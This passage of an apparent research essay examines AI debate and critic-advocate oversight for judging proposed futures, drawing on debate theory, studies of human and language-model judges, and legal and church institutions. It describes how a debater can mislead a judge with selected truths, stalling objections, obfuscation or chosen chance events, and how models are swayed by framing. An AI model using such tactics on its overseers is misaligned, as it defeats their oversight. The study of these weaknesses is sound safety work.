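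*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models a debate in which two debaters take turns truthfully revealing one feature of the world at a time. The judge hears only *N* statements from each side, and updates correctly on each fact but ignores why the debater chose it. The judge gets the right answer if it depends on no more than *N* features, because either debater can reveal them all without help. If it depends on *N* + 1 features, the judge's error can be as large as possible.

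Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether all of 20 institutions in a future are tolerable, and beforehand each seems equally likely to be tolerable or not. In fact they all are. The advocate has time to show ten of them, and the critic talks about something else. A judge like Kovařík and Carey's will put the chance that the other ten are all tolerable at 1 in 1,024. (A sceptical evaluator would do much better by asking why the critic hadn't pointed to an intolerable one.)

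A debater can also stall by raising points that sound serious and take a long time to answer. If each objection needs three replies and each side has ten turns, the advocate runs out of turns while answering the critic's fourth objection, however good the replies are.

A short hearing can still be enough, however. In the bell-curve model with 10,000 features and a mean of 1, the worst five features average −2.5 and the best five average 4.5. A trusting evaluator who hears all ten and averages them gets 1, the correct mean. If the mean is −3, the ten average −3. Hearing both sides corrects the trusting evaluator's mistake, even with 9,990 features unmentioned, because the two selections lie equally far from the mean in opposite directions.

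This works only if the two sides are evenly matched. Suppose good features are harder to convey, as Orwell and Karnofsky suggest, and the evaluator feels only half their value. The best five then seem to average about 2.3 and all ten slightly less than zero, so the evaluator rejects a future in which 84% of the features are good.

Kovařík and Carey derive a general version of this for debates in which each side adds independent pros or cons. The judge's error equals the strength of what one side left unsaid minus the strength of what the other side left unsaid. Suppose a future has 100 mild advantages, each worth 1 point, and five serious drawbacks, each costing 5. If each side makes five statements, the advocate scores 5 and the critic 25, so the future appears to be worth −20 when its true value is +75. The judge is off by 95 points because the advocate had no room for 95 of the advantages,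 while the critic listed every drawback.

One simple check is to run the debate again with the speakers in the opposite order. If a future gets 3 out of 10 when the critic speaks last and 7 when the advocate does, an evaluator can tell that at least one of those marks is wrong by 2 points or more, even without knowing the right answer. Agreement between the two marks is less reassuring, because in the example with 100 advantages the total would be −20 in either order.

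An advocate in that example would want to say "and there are 95 more advantages like these", but Kovařík and Carey's simple model doesn't allow this because each statement reveals a single feature. They consider such high-level claims, which the other side can challenge later, critical to the success of debate.

### What AI debate can settle

The debate method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 is built around such claims. They illustrate it with the question of where to go on holiday. One AI system says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. The first system objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing to add that it thinks would change the judge's mind.

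The objection about the passport is true and relevant, and it seems decisive, but a judge who stops there rejects Bali for no good reason. Judging a future on the critic's account alone likewise means deciding before hearing the reply. The exchange is also short, because each system picks the reply that matters most instead of listing everything there is to say about Alaska and Bali.

Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They support it with a theorem about debates judged by a procedure *H*, which can quickly check a finished debate about a question *q* and output yes or no. The first debater has a winning strategy if there is a statement *x*₀ such that, for every reply *x*₁, there is an answer *x*₂, and so on, with *H* outputting yes at the end. In symbols, ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …). With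 perfect play, such debates can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take far too long for the judge to follow.

Their method for counting prime numbers can be adapted to the safer future. The advocate claims that there are 10,000 murders a year among ten billion people, and the critic says there are more. The advocate must then split the population in half and give a figure for each half. If the total is too low, at least one of these figures is too low, and the critic says which. They split that half again, and after about 34 rounds they are arguing about one person. The judge checks a few sums and a single record. A summary of ten billion lives can therefore be one statement in a debate and still be open to challenge, which solves much of the problem of limited time.

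But the murders in a proposed future haven't happened, so the figure is a forecast. Irving and colleagues note that their method for checking a simulation works only if the simulation involves no chance. If chance is involved, a dishonest debater could choose a series of chance events that are each plausible but lead to an extremely unlikely result. They leave this problem open.

A deeper limit is that the theorem, like many experiments on debate, concerns questions with a correct answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), for example, debaters argued about stories that the judge hadn't read, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. A critic and an advocate who both tell the truth may have no such question to argue about. Suppose they agree on all the figures. The critic says that most of today's languages have died out in the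 proposed future, and the advocate says that nobody there goes hungry. Both statements are true, and neither refutes the other. Dividing them into smaller claims doesn't help, because the two sides disagree only about how much each fact matters.

If the evaluator already has firm weights, say 3 points for the languages and 10 for the hunger, arithmetic can settle the dispute and the theorem applies again. In the theorem, though, the correct answer is whatever perfect play leads *H* to say. If *H* is a person who gives more weight to whatever is described most vividly, perfect play includes finding the most vivid thing to say.

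Irving and colleagues recognise much of this. They write that somebody could easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs in a photograph and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They add that combining many considerations works perfectly if the judge can add them up, but may not work otherwise. As one remedy, they discuss letting a debater argue that the question can't be answered with confidence, for instance because Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar to compare. To defeat this argument, the other debater would have to find an advantage of Bali for which Alaska has no opposing advantage that the judge considers incomparable. For a choice between languages and food, "too dissimilar to compare" may be the honest answer, and the evaluator would then need some other way to decide.

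More recent theory has strengthened debate mainly on factual questions. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras address the problem of a debater who splits a false claim into so many parts that an honest opponent can't find the false one. In their method, one system splits the claim and a second estimates the probability that each part is true. The first system must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, so the second doesn't have to find the error. Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without much more computing power than a dishonest one, but this result is little help when both debaters are honest.

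One of those assumptions, stability, is also a problem for a rich future. It requires that the conclusion change little when the probabilities of the parts change slightly. A close verdict based on thousands of small value judgements may not be stable. With 10,000 considerations, adding 0.01 to the weight of each loss and subtracting 0.01 from the weight of each gain would lower the total by 100 points. A critic might do this without disputing any facts, by making everything in the future sound slightly sadder.

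## Whether evaluators correct for selected truths

The case for a full hearing depends on how evaluators treat information they haven't been given. In the theory of persuasion games, evaluators take the critic's silence as a sign that the undisclosed facts are favorable. The trusting evaluator in the bell-curve model ignores that silence. Psychologists and economists have tested which of these two evaluators real people resemble, and researchers have recently begun similar tests on AI systems that act as judges.

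### People who know they have heard one side

*On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) describes an experiment that made it obvious to people who read one side of a case that the other side was missing. About 140 students at San Jose State University read short versions of six real legal disputes. In one, a drugstore manager had a union representative arrested for talking to employees on the shop floor, and the representative sued for false arrest. Every student read a neutral summary of the facts. One group then read both sides' arguments and voted. The others read one side's arguments, or none, and predicted how many of 20 voters who had read both sides would favour the plaintiff. With each case, the instructions reminded them that the voters had seen more than they had.

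Students predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff after reading only the plaintiff's arguments, 9.5 after only the defendant's, and 11.3 after both. Those who had read only one side were also more confident. The ranges they were 90% sure contained the true number were 10.4 votes wide on average, compared with 11.1 for those who had read both sides. Their predictions were no more accurate, and those made after the plaintiff's arguments were less accurate. Brenner and colleagues think that confidence depends largely on how consistent the available evidence is, and one side's story is more consistent than two conflicting ones.

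A difference of 2.8 votes in 20 is fairly small, but it ranged from half a vote in one case to nearly six in another. It was largest where readers found both sides' arguments strong and about equally persuasive. That pattern rests on only six cases, but it is a bad sign for judging rich futures, where both the critic and the advocate have plenty of strong material.

The bias also grew when the arguments were longer and came from a person. In a later experiment, 203 students watched videos of actors giving four-minute closing speeches in two of the cases. Their predictions averaged 12.6 after the plaintiff's speech, 7.7 after the defendant's and 9.9 after both.

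Brenner and colleagues then tried a simple remedy on 149 students at Stanford. All of them read one side of each case, but half were asked, before predicting the votes, whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger. The gap between predictions made after reading the plaintiff's side and those made after reading the defendant's was 7.1 votes without the question and 2.7 with it. The students who answered the question expected the missing side to be only slightly weaker than the one they had read. The rest could presumably have worked this out too, but it seems they didn't think about it.

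These students predicted other people's votes rather than reaching their own verdicts. They could also guess the missing arguments easily, because those arguments contained no facts that weren't in the summary. An evaluator of futures would lack this advantage. After a day of murder stories, the evaluator might guess that the advocate would call the future safe on the whole, but could hardly guess that its murder rate is a hundredth of today's.

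### People who average what they can see

In *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), the economist Benjamin Enke studied what people do when the missing part consists of facts. He paid participants in Bonn to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. A participant first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed the remaining numbers on the side the participant had chosen. It added some from the other side only if there were fewer than three of these. Enke explained the rules and checked that participants understood them, so anyone who had guessed "above" could work out that every hidden number was below 100, and so about 70 on average.

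In one round, the four visible numbers were 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Counting each of the two hidden numbers as 70 lowers the estimate to 110, which happened to be exactly right. A control group of 38 people, whose screens showed a 70 in place of each hidden number, guessed 109.8 on average. The 74 people who had to remember the hidden numbers for themselves guessed 119.4 on average, almost halfway from 110 to the mistaken answer of 130.

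Across all rounds, the second group's estimates were roughly halfway between the correct estimate and the average of the visible numbers. But few individuals aimed for the halfway point. In this group and two similar ones, 60% of participants best fitted one of two exact rules, either allowing fully for the hidden numbers or ignoring them completely, as the trusting evaluator does.

Practice didn't help, even when people learned the right answer after each of several rounds. Harder arithmetic made the neglect worse, although the hidden numbers were no harder to infer. An on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers helped most, roughly halving the neglect. Enke concludes that, for many people, the missing information never came to mind. This fits the Stanford result, where a single question about the other side removed more than half of the bias.

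The bell-curve model gives a rough idea of what neglect of this size could do. With 10,000 features and a mean of 1, the five worst features average −2.5. An evaluator whose estimate is halfway between the correct one and the average of the critic's examples puts the mean at about −0.75 and rejects the future. If a reminder halves the neglect, the estimate rises to about 0.1, just enough for approval.

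That calculation extrapolates far from an experiment about six numbers. Enke's participants got their information from a computer, which has no intent to mislead, so they may have been less guarded than people listening to a declared opponent. On the other hand, they knew exactly how the computer chose what to show them, and nobody would know that about a critic.

*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from others' results. The bias was worse when the others were more sophisticated. If this carries over to descriptions, evaluators would find it harder to correct for a more skilled critic, who would also be better at finding bad news.

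### Silence, competition and bad news

Enke's participants had to allow for a mechanical rule, whereas those in Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021) faced opponents who chose what to disclose. One player knew a fact and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and a second player then had to act. In theory, unravelling should lead to almost complete disclosure. In practice, the first players revealed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many of the second players weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. An evaluator would make the equivalent mistake by failing to conclude, when a critic doesn't mention the murder rate, that it must be low. Feedback is little help here, since hardly anyone will choose between whole futures often enough to learn from experience.

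The advocate can supply the missing facts, but people may still not weigh the two sides correctly. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman presented students and other adults with competing arguments about managing urban growth and about whether an extremist group should be able to hold a rally. Competition changed the arguments' influence but did not eliminate it. An argument's strength mattered more than how often people heard it. This supports giving the advocate a turn, but only if the advocate has a strong argument. Repeating "most people there are content" may do little to counter one memorable story.

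Bad news may also affect evaluators more than good news does. *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (2001), a widely cited review by Roy Baumeister and other psychologists, concludes that bad events, feedback and impressions generally affect people more than good ones. In *Rethinking the Negativity Bias* (2018), the philosopher Jennifer Corns argues that psychologists should reject this as a general principle. One difficulty is that the meaning of "stronger" is unclear without a common measure of how large good and bad events are. The disagreement matters because a short hearing of both sides is fair only if good and bad news carry similar weight.

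A new future may be at a disadvantage before the critic says anything. Brenner and colleagues mention several earlier studies in which people seemed to assume that whatever an option's description left out was below average. Evaluators know the present from living in it, but every description of a complex future leaves almost everything out.

### When an AI system makes the case

People judging the work of an AI system that knows more than they do may err mainly by trusting it too much, and a critic could help correct this.

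In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave each of 192 online participants four difficult questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first guessed alone, then discussed each question with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They knew that the model was usually right, and it had originally answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of the participants began by reading arguments the model had written for both answers.

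Participants were right 55% of the time before they consulted the model and 71% afterwards. They would have reached 75% by simply accepting its original answers. Those who had read both arguments ended at 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, which isn't a clear enough difference to show that the arguments helped overall. But when the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments did better. (The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.)

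The arguments seem to have worked by making people harder to convince. On average, participants who hadn't read them moved towards the model's answer by enough to take someone from 50% to about 83% confidence, compared with about 74% for those who had. Those who had read the arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall. If most proposals are good, this extra resistance will often be unnecessary, but it is desirable in a critic whose job is to catch the occasional siren world.

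In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched an AI system's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Finding more information doesn't help much if people look for it with the answer already in mind.

The critic may also be an AI system, and such systems are now very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy for the United Kingdom, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, then rated their agreement again. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. Across the first two experiments, AI moved opinions by about 14 points out of 100 more than an unrelated chat did. The figure for a group of 56 elite debaters,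 including four world champions, was about 8 points.

The AI's advantage probably came mainly from how much it could say. It replied with nearly 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers made it write at human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had come back for coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved people.

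The people in these conversations responded more like someone who adds up every point made than like the trusting evaluator, who averages them. A critic would therefore do best to keep making points. This tendency would also put a human advocate at a serious disadvantage against an AI critic.

True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was wrong. Banning false statements would therefore protect the evaluator from false beliefs about particular facts, but might not make the critic much less persuasive.

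Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. Among those who responded, the effect of talking to the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. So even if a critic can get a future rejected on the day of the hearing, a lasting rejection may be much harder to get. But each conversation had only one persuader and no reply from the other side. Opinions about familiar policies may also revert more easily than opinions about a future that people know only from the critic.

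### AI systems as evaluators

The evidence so far is mixed on whether an AI system used in place of the human evaluator would notice what a description leaves out. It might, because it could read far more of the future than a person could and would never get tired.

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested 14 language models on 1,090 rumours about six news events. The models read truthful material selected to make a rumour seem credible, although none of it stated the rumour as fact. Twelve of the 14 accepted more than 65% of the rumours, often with high confidence. For instance, a model might read that a police officer was present when an attack began and that he later died, then conclude that he was the first person killed.

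The models drew conclusions from what the truthful material suggested, much as readers do in Grice's account. Hu and colleagues tried taking a majority vote among five runs, and having another model review the same evidence along with the first models' reports. Neither did much to solve the problem, and acceptance stayed above half. Asking whether any single item directly supported the rumour helped more. Warning the models when none did raised the accuracy of their decisions by 5.6 to 29 percentage points.

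The material was chosen to mislead the models, so these rates don't measure how often they go wrong in ordinary reading, but critics choose their material too. The failure of the second review also shows why an advocate could be worth having. A reviewer who reads only what the critic selected is in the same position as the first evaluator, but an advocate can add facts the critic left out, such as the murder rate.

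AI judges can also err when they see evidence on both sides. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) had them check claims against evidence and label each one "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". Four recent models picked a side on between 21% and 48% of the 150 claims labelled "conflicting" in one dataset, even though their instructions told them not to. One of the claims was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence contradicted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear certain masks for a long time. A panel of three AI judges called the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 96%.

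When Xu asked two of the judge models in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was mixed, they identified the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where they had picked a side. In a choice between dying languages and an end to hunger, such a judge might detect both considerations and still report a clear winner. But nobody has independently checked the dataset's labels, so some of the supposed mistakes may be reasonable readings.

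### When a critic helps an AI judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides the most direct evidence in favour of critics. In its experiments, a stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended it. In some trials, a second copy of that model also assessed the solution as a critic. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

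Adding the critic improved the judge's performance in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. Judges improved mainly by approving fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but it makes sense that a critic is useful if it notices things the evaluator would miss and the evaluator then checks whether they are true and important.

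The critic in this experiment could agree with the solution, so its disagreement was informative. A critic that must give the worst account of every future will object even to the good ones, so the evaluator learns nothing from the fact that it objected.

Letting the two sides answer each other made no measurable difference, and almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, which suggests that the advocate adds little. But the judge had the full problem and solution, and could test an alleged bug directly. An evaluator of a rich future can't test the critic's stories this way, and may need figures from the advocate. Elasky and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, with questions about a written passage, debate was most useful when the judge couldn't read the passage. Someone evaluating a rich future is closer to that position, because they see only the parts that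 somebody points out.

### Models that change their verdict with the wording

A framing effect occurs when describing the same thing differently changes the verdict. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tested language models for this effect in decisions about moral dilemmas, medical priorities, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. They reworded each case or its options, aiming to keep the facts the same, and recorded how often a model switched to the other option. Three small models switched in 28.6% of cases on average.

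That figure needs a baseline, because models also switch when someone rewords the case without trying to influence them. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Change to the description | Decisions that switched | Decisions that switched after a plain rewording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emphasising different values | 36–47% | 18–22% |
| Emphasising short-term or long-term effects | 23–38% | 16–23% |
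| More vivid wording | 9–17% | 11–19% |

Emphasising different values had by far the clearest effect. One example changed "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate". The two descriptions probably differ in factual content, since only the first includes the claim that the post is harmful. But both might be accurate descriptions of the same post, and a critic would choose the first and an advocate the second.

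Vivid rewording had no more effect than plain rewording. This is mildly reassuring about critics who rely on gripping stories, at least when the evaluator is an AI system. But the vivid versions were only short phrases, such as "hit censor, stopping it from spreading" in place of "censor the post", so they provide little evidence about the effect of a day of murder stories. Hwang and colleagues also found that the existing remedies they tried, including instructions in the prompt, didn't reliably make the models more stable and sometimes made things worse. Altering the models' internal processing worked better.

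*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger shift. Wang and Zhang asked 82 models to imagine a vote in which every living person chooses A or B. Everybody who chooses A survives, while those who choose B survive only if enough other people choose it too. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials under one wording and 68.8% under another. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's went only from 25% to 35%.

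Wang and Zhang treat the two wordings as logically equivalent, but each leaves something out. The first states that anyone who chooses A will survive and that people who choose B may die, but omits that everybody survives if B wins. The second includes that fact but doesn't explicitly state that people who choose A are safe whatever happens. A careful reader could infer both missing facts. The models' choices mostly followed what the wording made explicit, so the experiment is a small version of the critic and the advocate describing the same future. But it used only one pair of wordings, and another pair might have had a much weaker effect.

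### Testing approval of a whole future

Nobody in these experiments was asked to approve or reject a whole future. Most of the experiments scored people or models against a known answer, such as the average of six numbers or whether a program works, so researchers could identify mistakes. There is no known answer for checking an evaluator who rejects a future after hearing the critic. The experiments on policies and dilemmas come closer, since participants judge what should happen. But they show only that descriptions change people's opinions, and usually can't show which opinion was better. Karnofsky did survey people about whole societies, but used only descriptions intended to make those societies attractive.

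One way to get around the missing answer is to invent a society small enough to describe completely. It could be a town of 200 people, with a one-minute account of each person's year. Hearing every account takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, which is feasible for paid participants. The standard of comparison is then the share of these fully informed participants who would approve the town as the future of their own community.

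Other participants would hear much less. One group would hear five accounts chosen by a critic, and another would hear five chosen by an advocate. Two groups would hear both sets, in opposite orders. A final group would hear only the critic's, but would first say how strong they expected the advocate's case to be, as the Stanford students did. The study would need about 390 people in each group, or roughly 2,300 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approval from 50% to 40%.

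After giving their verdict, everybody would estimate a few facts about the town, such as how many residents had suffered violence and how many were content. They would then learn the true figures and decide again, and give a final verdict a month later. If the critic's audience rejects the town far more often than the fully informed group does, but changes its mind on learning the figures, the critic succeeded by misleading people about how typical the examples were. If the audience still rejects the town while knowing the right figures, the stories themselves are causing the rejection, which may reflect either a bias or a considered objection. If most of the fully informed group rejects the town as well, the critic was probably right about it.

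Researchers could also vary the size of the town. If the bell-curve model is roughly right, the critic should do worse with 20 residents and better with 2,000, given the same mix of good and bad lives. Hearing about all 2,000 would take more than 33 hours, so the larger version would need participants willing to spend a week on it.

The study could also include a present-day town by basing one description on a real town's records. Some participants would learn that the town already exists, and others would think it was a proposal. If a critic could persuade people to reject the town only when they thought it was new, that would be strong evidence of status quo bias. But participants lose nothing by rejecting an imaginary town, and people might judge more carefully if they had to live with the result.

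## How existing institutions restrain truthful opponents

Some institutions hear true objections to a proposal before approving something people will have to live with. American environmental law lets opponents delay a railway, and the Catholic Church once employed an official to argue against every candidate for sainthood. Courts and financial regulators limit how selectively people may use the truth. These institutions have much longer records than any experiment, but nobody designed them to judge whole futures, and the comparison with the critic is a loose analogy rather than a published finding.

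### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) became law in the United States in 1970. It requires a federal agency to publish an environmental impact statement before it builds, funds or permits anything likely to affect the environment significantly. According to the Act's text, in the U.S. Code's *Congressional declaration of national environmental policy*, the statement must cover the project's foreseeable, unavoidable harms and a reasonable range of alternatives, so the agency itself has to write much of what a critic of the project would say.

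The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) explains that NEPA doesn't tell agencies which decision to make or require them to choose the least harmful option. An agency can describe every harm a project would do, conclude that the benefits are greater, and go ahead with it.

Opponents get their power from the courts. People whom a project would harm can sue the agency that approved it, arguing that the agency overlooked or misjudged something. If the judge agrees, the court usually cancels the approval until the agency has done the work properly, though it sometimes leaves the approval in place in the meantime.

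An opponent gains little in court from a harm that the impact statement already describes well, however terrible it is, and more from a harm that the agency left out. A complex future would have endless harms to leave out, and even a road has enough to give agencies a reason to write too much. The Council on Environmental Quality (2020), the White House office that oversees NEPA, found that the final statements for 656 projects and other actions from 2013 to 2018 had a median length of 447 pages and an average of 661. In 2023 Congress set a general limit of 150 to 300 pages and a deadline of two years.

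The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 statements. The median time to complete one was 2.2 years in 2024, down from 3.6 years in 2019. Agencies finished 118 of the statements within a year but took between 13 and 14 years to finish 15 others.

These figures don't show how much of the delay opponents caused. They include pauses for any reason, such as a change of plan or a lack of money, and the Council didn't try to identify the causes. They also omit statements that agencies withdrew, so they leave out projects whose backers gave up halfway. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, argues that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay. About 1% or fewer of federal actions require an impact statement, the full form of review.

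### How often the challengers win

According to the Congressional Research Service, opponents have historically challenged fewer than 1% of the federal actions that NEPA covers. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* analyzes more than 1,400 of the cases that reached court. In 26% of rulings, the judge found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to revise its analysis. The median project spent a year and seven months in court, and 7% spent more than six years there.

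A think tank that wants to reform the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) concludes that litigation mostly obstructs useful projects. The legal scholar Eric Biber disputes this in Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025). The think tank counted only lawsuits with decisions in a legal database, and the ones it missed may have ended sooner. Biber adds that a low success rate doesn't show that the lawsuits lacked merit. The threat of a lawsuit may also have improved projects that nobody challenged, or stopped people from proposing others.

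An AI system that expected a critic to attack its proposals would have similar incentives. It might repair the proposals before showing them to anyone, or it might never propose a good future that was easy to attack. Neither effect would appear in a record of the evaluator's verdicts.

In one of the Institute's own examples, opponents found a real flaw in an environmental review, but the delay left the owls they wanted to protect exposed to another danger. In 2012 the US Forest Service planned to thin and burn vegetation on about 7,000 acres in northern California to reduce the risk of wildfire. An environmental group sued in 2013 to protect the northern spotted owl. In 2017 a judge agreed that the Forest Service had not looked carefully enough at the owl's habitat, and halted the project. The Forest Service supplied more information and won in 2018, then again on appeal in 2019. In 2020,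 before the work had properly begun, the largest fire in California's history burned the whole area. The Institute admits that nobody can tell how much difference the thinning would have made.

Since 2023 the Act has also required agencies, when they consider doing nothing, to analyse the environmental harm that would result. This partly corrects the worst-account rule's exemption for the present, but only for environmental harm.

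### Which harms belong in the account

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) concerned a proposed 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A federal board held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and published over 3,600 pages of analysis and supporting material before approving the railway in 2021. Opponents complained that the board had not fully analysed the extra drilling in the basin or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. An appeals court agreed and cancelled the approval in 2023.

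All eight justices who took part voted to reverse that decision. The majority held that an agency must study the effects of the project in front of it, including pollution that drifts elsewhere or appears later, but need not study those of separate projects, such as oil wells, even if the railway would foreseeably lead to them. It also held that judges should accept an agency's choices about what to cover and in how much detail, if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". A flawed statement doesn't necessarily invalidate an approval, unless there is reason to think that a better one might have changed the agency's decision.

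The majority wanted to stop opponents from using NEPA as "a blunt and haphazard tool" to delay construction. It thought fear of lawsuits had made agencies write ever longer environmental impact statements, while fewer projects were built and those that were built cost more.

An account limited to the project itself omits the effects of the oil that the railway was mainly meant to move. The board had estimated that the additional oil could produce up to 0.1% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, about as much as Sweden. One member dissented from the approval, arguing that the board could have refused permission because of such effects. Under a similar rule, a critic could describe what an AI system's plan does directly but might have to leave out what other people would foreseeably do as a result, which for many plans would be the most important part.

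Three justices agreed with the result for a narrower reason. Justice Sotomayor argued that the board didn't need to study the harms of drilling and refining because the law gave it no power to reject the railway over those harms. That reasoning would rarely restrain a critic of futures, because any kind of fact could matter to an evaluator who can reject a future for any reason.

Agencies won 92% of the appeals decided in 2025 after the ruling, compared with 71% for the year as a whole, according to Danko, Hernandez and Wagner in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*. But the 92% figure covers only about a dozen cases. Four of them involved the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which won all eight of its cases in 2025, so the difference may partly reflect which agencies were in court. The Supreme Court had also sided with the agency in every earlier NEPA case.

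### The devil's advocate

For about four centuries, the Catholic Church gave one official a job very close to the critic's. Pope Sixtus V established the office of promoter of the faith, better known as the devil's advocate, in 1587. The *Catholic Encyclopedia* (1907) describes the promoter's duty as preparing every possible argument against a candidate for sainthood, even ones that might seem slight.

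The promoter could slow a case down, because the candidate's supporters had to answer his objections before it could advance, but he could not veto it. Theologians and cardinals considered the objections together with the replies, and the pope made the final decision.

Cases could still take centuries. The theologian Robert Bellarmine died in 1621, and the Church didn't declare him a saint until 1930. According to the *Catholic Encyclopedia*, a large majority voted in his favour each time his case came up. The encyclopedia attributes the delay partly to a few influential cardinals who voted against him, but more to politics, since the French court disliked his views on papal power. So a long delay under the old system doesn't show that the promoter's arguments caused it.

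In 1983 Pope John Paul II changed the procedure for canonizing saints. An official called a relator supervises a historical study of the candidate's life, which is supposed to include the unfavourable evidence. The promoter of the faith now chairs a meeting of theologians instead of arguing against the candidate.

The Church then canonised far more people. Paul VI canonised 84 people in his 15 years as pope, about 6 a year, while John Paul II canonised 482 in 26 years, about 18 a year. Large groups of martyrs account for most of both totals, including 103 people who died in Korea, 117 in Vietnam and 120 in China, so we can't conclude from the totals alone that the devil's advocate had been holding other candidates back. But even without the five largest groups, the rate rose from about 1.5 a year to more than 5.

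However, weakening the promoter was only one of several changes. The Church also halved the number of miracles usually required and shortened the waiting period after a candidate's death. The pope who rewrote the rules wanted more saints, particularly from countries that had few, so he might have canonised many more people even under the old procedure.

The economists Robert Barro and Rachel McCleary studied the Church's choices since 1590, excluding martyrs, in *Saints Marching In* (2016). They found that the number of canonisations in a region depended strongly on how many people there had already been beatified, the stage before canonisation. Since about 1900, the Church seems to have chosen more candidates where it faced competition from Protestants. Even so, John Paul II and his successor, Benedict XVI, chose people at a much higher rate than earlier popes. Almost all of their choices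 came after the reform, so the new procedure or the two popes' own preferences might explain the higher rate.

Even if the reform did cause the increase, that wouldn't show whether the old promoter had mostly blocked unworthy candidates or worthy ones, because the Church has no independent list of saints to check its decisions against. Someone evaluating futures likewise has no independent list of which ones are good.

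The Church still seeks out opponents but does not give them the promoter's powers. Christopher Hitchens, a journalist who had written a hostile book about Mother Teresa, testified against her to church officials in Washington. The Church beatified her in 2003, only six years after her death, and canonised her in 2016.

### Prejudice and missing context in court

Trials are a more direct model for restricting the critic, because judges decide which true facts a jury may hear. Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an American judge may exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, misleading the jury or needless repetition substantially outweigh its value as proof. The committee that drafted the rule defined unfair prejudice as an undue tendency to suggest a decision on an improper basis, often an emotional one. Because the danger must substantially outweigh the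 value, the jury hears the evidence when the two are about equal.

In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), prosecutors had to prove that a man accused of illegally possessing a gun had a previous conviction for a serious crime. He offered to admit the conviction, but the prosecutors refused because they wanted the jury to hear that the crime was an assault causing serious injury. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the trial judge should have accepted the offer. The type of crime added almost nothing to the proof, but it might have led jurors to convict him for being violent.

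A judge could treat the critic's 10,000 murder stories similarly, by allowing a handful and giving only a count of the rest. But the details of the assault were unimportant because the law required only proof of a conviction, whereas an evaluator has to decide how bad the murders are, and a detailed story may be the best evidence of that. The Court said that prosecutors may normally tell a full story instead of reducing their case to bare admissions.

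Experiments suggest that it is also hard to tell which evidence will prejudice people. Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006), in *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*, gave mock jurors different versions of a murder trial. Gruesome verbal descriptions had no effect on the conviction rate. Neutral and gruesome photographs both raised it, so a judge who excluded only the gruesome ones would not have removed the whole effect.

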